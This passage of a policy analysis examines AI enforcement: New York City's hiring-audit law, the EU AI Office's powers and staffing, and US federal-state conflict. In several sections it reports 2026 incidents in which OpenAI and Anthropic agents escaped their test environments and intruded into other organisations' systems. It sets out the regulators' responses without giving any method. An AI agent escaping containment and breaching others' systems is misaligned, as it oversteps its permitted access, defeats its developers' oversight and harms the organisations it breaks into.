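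A better helpline would probably not produce many more complaints, because even applicants who know that software scored them cannot tell whether the software's audit was sound. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) tells employers that breaches are often found only through structured reviews.

The department carried out one such review, of 32 companies, and found a single problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and method they used, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. The department had a workbook for investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office, but made little use of either.

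If all 17 problems were real breaches, the department caught about 6 percent of them. Its overall detection rate must be lower, because it chose the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit, which left out any that had ignored the law entirely.

Becker's formula gives a sense of how weak this deterrent is. Suppose the law covered 1,000 employers and each had one breach that lasted a year. A department that reviewed 32 of them and caught 6 percent of their breaches would punish about 0.2 percent of offenders. Even at the maximum fine, the expected penalty for each offender would be about $1,000, far less than an audit is likely to cost. Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, but the number would have to be very small for the expected penalty to be a serious deterrent.

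### The city's reply and the new commissioner

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that does few checks is unlikely to find violations. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask companies to demonstrate their software.

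According to Timko and Schmidt, it refused to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had already found. These steps would have raised the chance of detection the most.

Since that reply, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and took office at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that a new research and analytics division will help with data-heavy investigations. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine has also set out a plan to apply existing laws to AI, according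 to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

Levine can issue subpoenas, so the department could ask a sample of large employers, including those that publish nothing, which hiring tools they use and how much weight they give the scores. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which could also help if it counts the employers that use them. But the department has to divide its attention between hiring software and hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, which anger many more consumers.

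### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office spent a year in talks with developers before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had earlier given the European Parliament slightly higher numbers: more than 140 staff at the AI Office, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists.

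If a thorough examination of one developer takes ten people six months, all 36 could complete about seven a year by doing nothing else. That would roughly cover the leading developers, much better than New York City's record, but it would leave nobody to read incident reports, answer questions or investigate the many other companies that release general-purpose models.

The office's access to evidence is better than its staffing. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the office demand a model's weights and source code, the machines the model runs on, and any access the developer's own employees have. To keep its tests secret, the office can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. The Commission can appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have had a contract with the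 developer in the past twelve months.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), developers can be punished for refusing a request for information, so they cannot simply withhold evidence and wait for the Commission to prove its case another way. A private auditor in Illinois would have no rights comparable to the Commission's.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it must give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing to its preliminary findings. The company can then ask to see the file, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years to act, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from when it ends. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as stopping a model from going on the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

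### The first cases

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and got into the systems of other organisations. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with silence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

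By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

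OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office found these documents insufficient and used its new powers to demand more. Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulation should work this way, with regulators talking to companies first and making legal demands if the talks are unsatisfactory. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. In November it asked the two companies for more details.

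On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Four months from new powers to a possible formal case is quick. But the incidents were unusually easy to detect, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced them and the victims could confirm them. They are weak evidence of whether the office would discover a breach that a developer kept quiet, such as a risk assessment that left out an alarming test result. To find hidden breaches, the office depends on its own inspections and on insiders, who can report through a secure whistleblower tool.

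In an open letter to EU leaders in November, Stuart Russell and other signatories also asked the Commission, according to Uuk, to follow its information requests with stronger measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their call for ways to verify developers' claims deserves priority, because the Commission cannot justify a severe sanction if it has only the developer's account of what happened.

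### Whether the AI Act covers tests

Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no case.

The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. That wording would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

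The two provisions could be reconciled if Article 55 applies to any model its developer has already put on the EU market, including during further tests, while a model that has never been released outside the company stays exempt. Whether OpenAI is exempt would then depend largely on which models escaped. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship. If it was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it hard to claim an exemption for testing before release.

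The agents reached the real world, and the Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This is a weaker argument against the exemption, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and a developer that meant to keep its agents in a closed environment did not plan such a trial.

The Commission also has to connect the incidents to Europe, because the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market. It has asked both companies where in the EU the incidents had effects. The hacking of a platform that European developers use every day might be enough to establish that connection, even if the platform's servers are in America.

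If either company appeals, the EU's courts will make the final decision, probably years from now. If they rule for the companies, the EU will be unable to use the AI Act against models that a developer keeps for internal use, however capable they are. Ordinary laws against computer intrusion would still apply, but prosecutors usually have to show intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts without instructions.

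### How quickly older EU laws led to fines

The AI Act's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 percent of turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum at 4 percent under the GDPR and 6 percent under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Those two laws have an enforcement record, which is a better guide to what the AI Office will do than its list of powers.

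National authorities enforce the GDPR. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European office takes the lead. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland, whose authority had about 110 staff at the end of 2018. The Irish authority took almost three years to decide a case against WhatsApp. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, but other countries' authorities objected that this was too low. The final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million.

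In May 2023, Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, the largest GDPR fine recorded against the company so far. The fine came five years after the law took effect and was just over 1 percent of Meta's turnover in the previous year. A company applying Becker's formula should therefore assume a fine well below the legal maximum and discount it further for the delay.

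A national authority can act faster, as France's did when it fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the GDPR began. The French authority could decide without waiting for Ireland because Google did not yet have what the law counted as a main European office.

The Commission itself enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, as it does the AI Act against model providers. Lawfare argues that this avoids the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR. Those platforms' duties began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. Two years later, it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and withholding data from researchers. By then, more than a hundred officials were working on the law.

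| Law | Who enforces it | Highest maximum fine | First formal steps | An early large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | National authorities | 4% of turnover | Complaints on the first day, May 2018 | Google, €50 million, after 8 months |
| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Commission | 6% | Case against X after 4 months | X, €120 million, after 27 months |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission | 3% | Information requests in the first month | None by early December 2026 |

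Central enforcement ended the arguments between countries, but the first fine was still slow. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic took as long as the one against X, it would end around the start of 2029, after the company had replaced the models involved several times.

A regulator can often correct a fault much sooner than it can punish one. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over an app that paid users to watch videos, and threatened to suspend the payments. TikTok suspended them itself within two days, and 105 days after the case opened it made a binding promise never to bring them back to the EU. In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check.

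In both cases, the company could fix the problem by changing or withdrawing one feature, and it faced an immediate threat of losing access to the market. The AI Office has similar tools, since it can order interim measures and make a developer's promises binding. These tools should work for a missing safeguard or a badly isolated test environment, but they are less useful once someone has stolen a model.

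The Digital Services Act also charges the largest platforms a yearly fee towards the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission calculated it, and in September 2025 an EU court told the Commission to set its method in a different kind of legal act, but did not object to the fee itself. The AI Act of 2024 had no such fee. A 0.01 percent charge on a developer with a turnover of $68 billion would raise $6.8 million a year, enough to pay for several dozen specialists.

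### Whether national authorities are ready

The AI Office supervises most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the others. Banks, border police and employers that use other providers' software will therefore mostly deal with national authorities.

Member states had to name these authorities by August 2025, and many were late. A year after that deadline, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still warned that enforcement would depend on member states designating them properly and giving them enough resources. Postponing the high-risk duties gives governments until December 2027 to prepare, but it also removes the deadline that might have made them hire staff sooner.

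From the same date, those authorities will have a lot to read, because some deployers must send them the results of their fundamental rights assessments. The Commission has drafted a standard template for these and plans to turn it into an automated tool, which should make it easier to spot assessments that are empty or copied. The authorities will also have to respond quickly to reports of serious incidents.

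Under the AI Act, any national authority can act against a risky system sold on its own market, whereas the GDPR gives a single country the lead. The authority then notifies the others, and its measure counts as justified across the EU if nobody objects within three months. A well-staffed authority could therefore protect people throughout the EU, even if the provider has its office in a country with a weak authority. But every authority may wait for another to do the expensive investigation.

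American state agencies have similar problems. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell staff when they use it. The state's human rights department was supposed to issue rules on how to give this notice, but it postponed them in June, according to Cunningham and Witt. Employers must therefore give notice before the state has specified how, and officials would find it awkward to punish those who do it incorrectly.

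### The federal challenge to state laws

The federal government is also trying to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

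An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress can pass a statute that overrides it (pre-emption). Congress has so far declined to do this for state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

Without a statute, the administration has to persuade judges that the state laws break the Constitution. One argument is that a state may not excessively burden trade between states, and California's rules affect models that developers train and sell across the country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states must house pigs if they want to sell pork in California, so this argument is hard to win unless a law favours local companies.

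A free speech challenge could do more damage to laws that depend on disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, because the judges thought the state was forcing companies to express opinions on controversial questions. A developer could say the same about a law that makes it publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state would answer that it is asking for facts about a product, such as which tests the developer ran, and courts give states much more freedom to require those. Audits that are sent to a regulator but not published would be less exposed to this challenge.

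A lawsuit can weaken a law while it is pending, even if it eventually fails. If a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a court or Congress will remove a rule before anyone punishes a breach, the expected penalty falls by 40 percent. States also hesitate to hire investigators for a law that may disappear. Colorado replaced its AI Act within weeks of xAI's lawsuit, before any judge had ruled on the law's validity.

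California has kept enforcing its laws despite the federal pressure. In November it sued OpenAI over the July test in which agents hacked another company's platform, seeking an injunction as well as civil penalties. A court order on how OpenAI isolates its agents could matter far more to a company of its size than a $1 million fine, because the order would apply to every later test and a judge could punish OpenAI for ignoring it.
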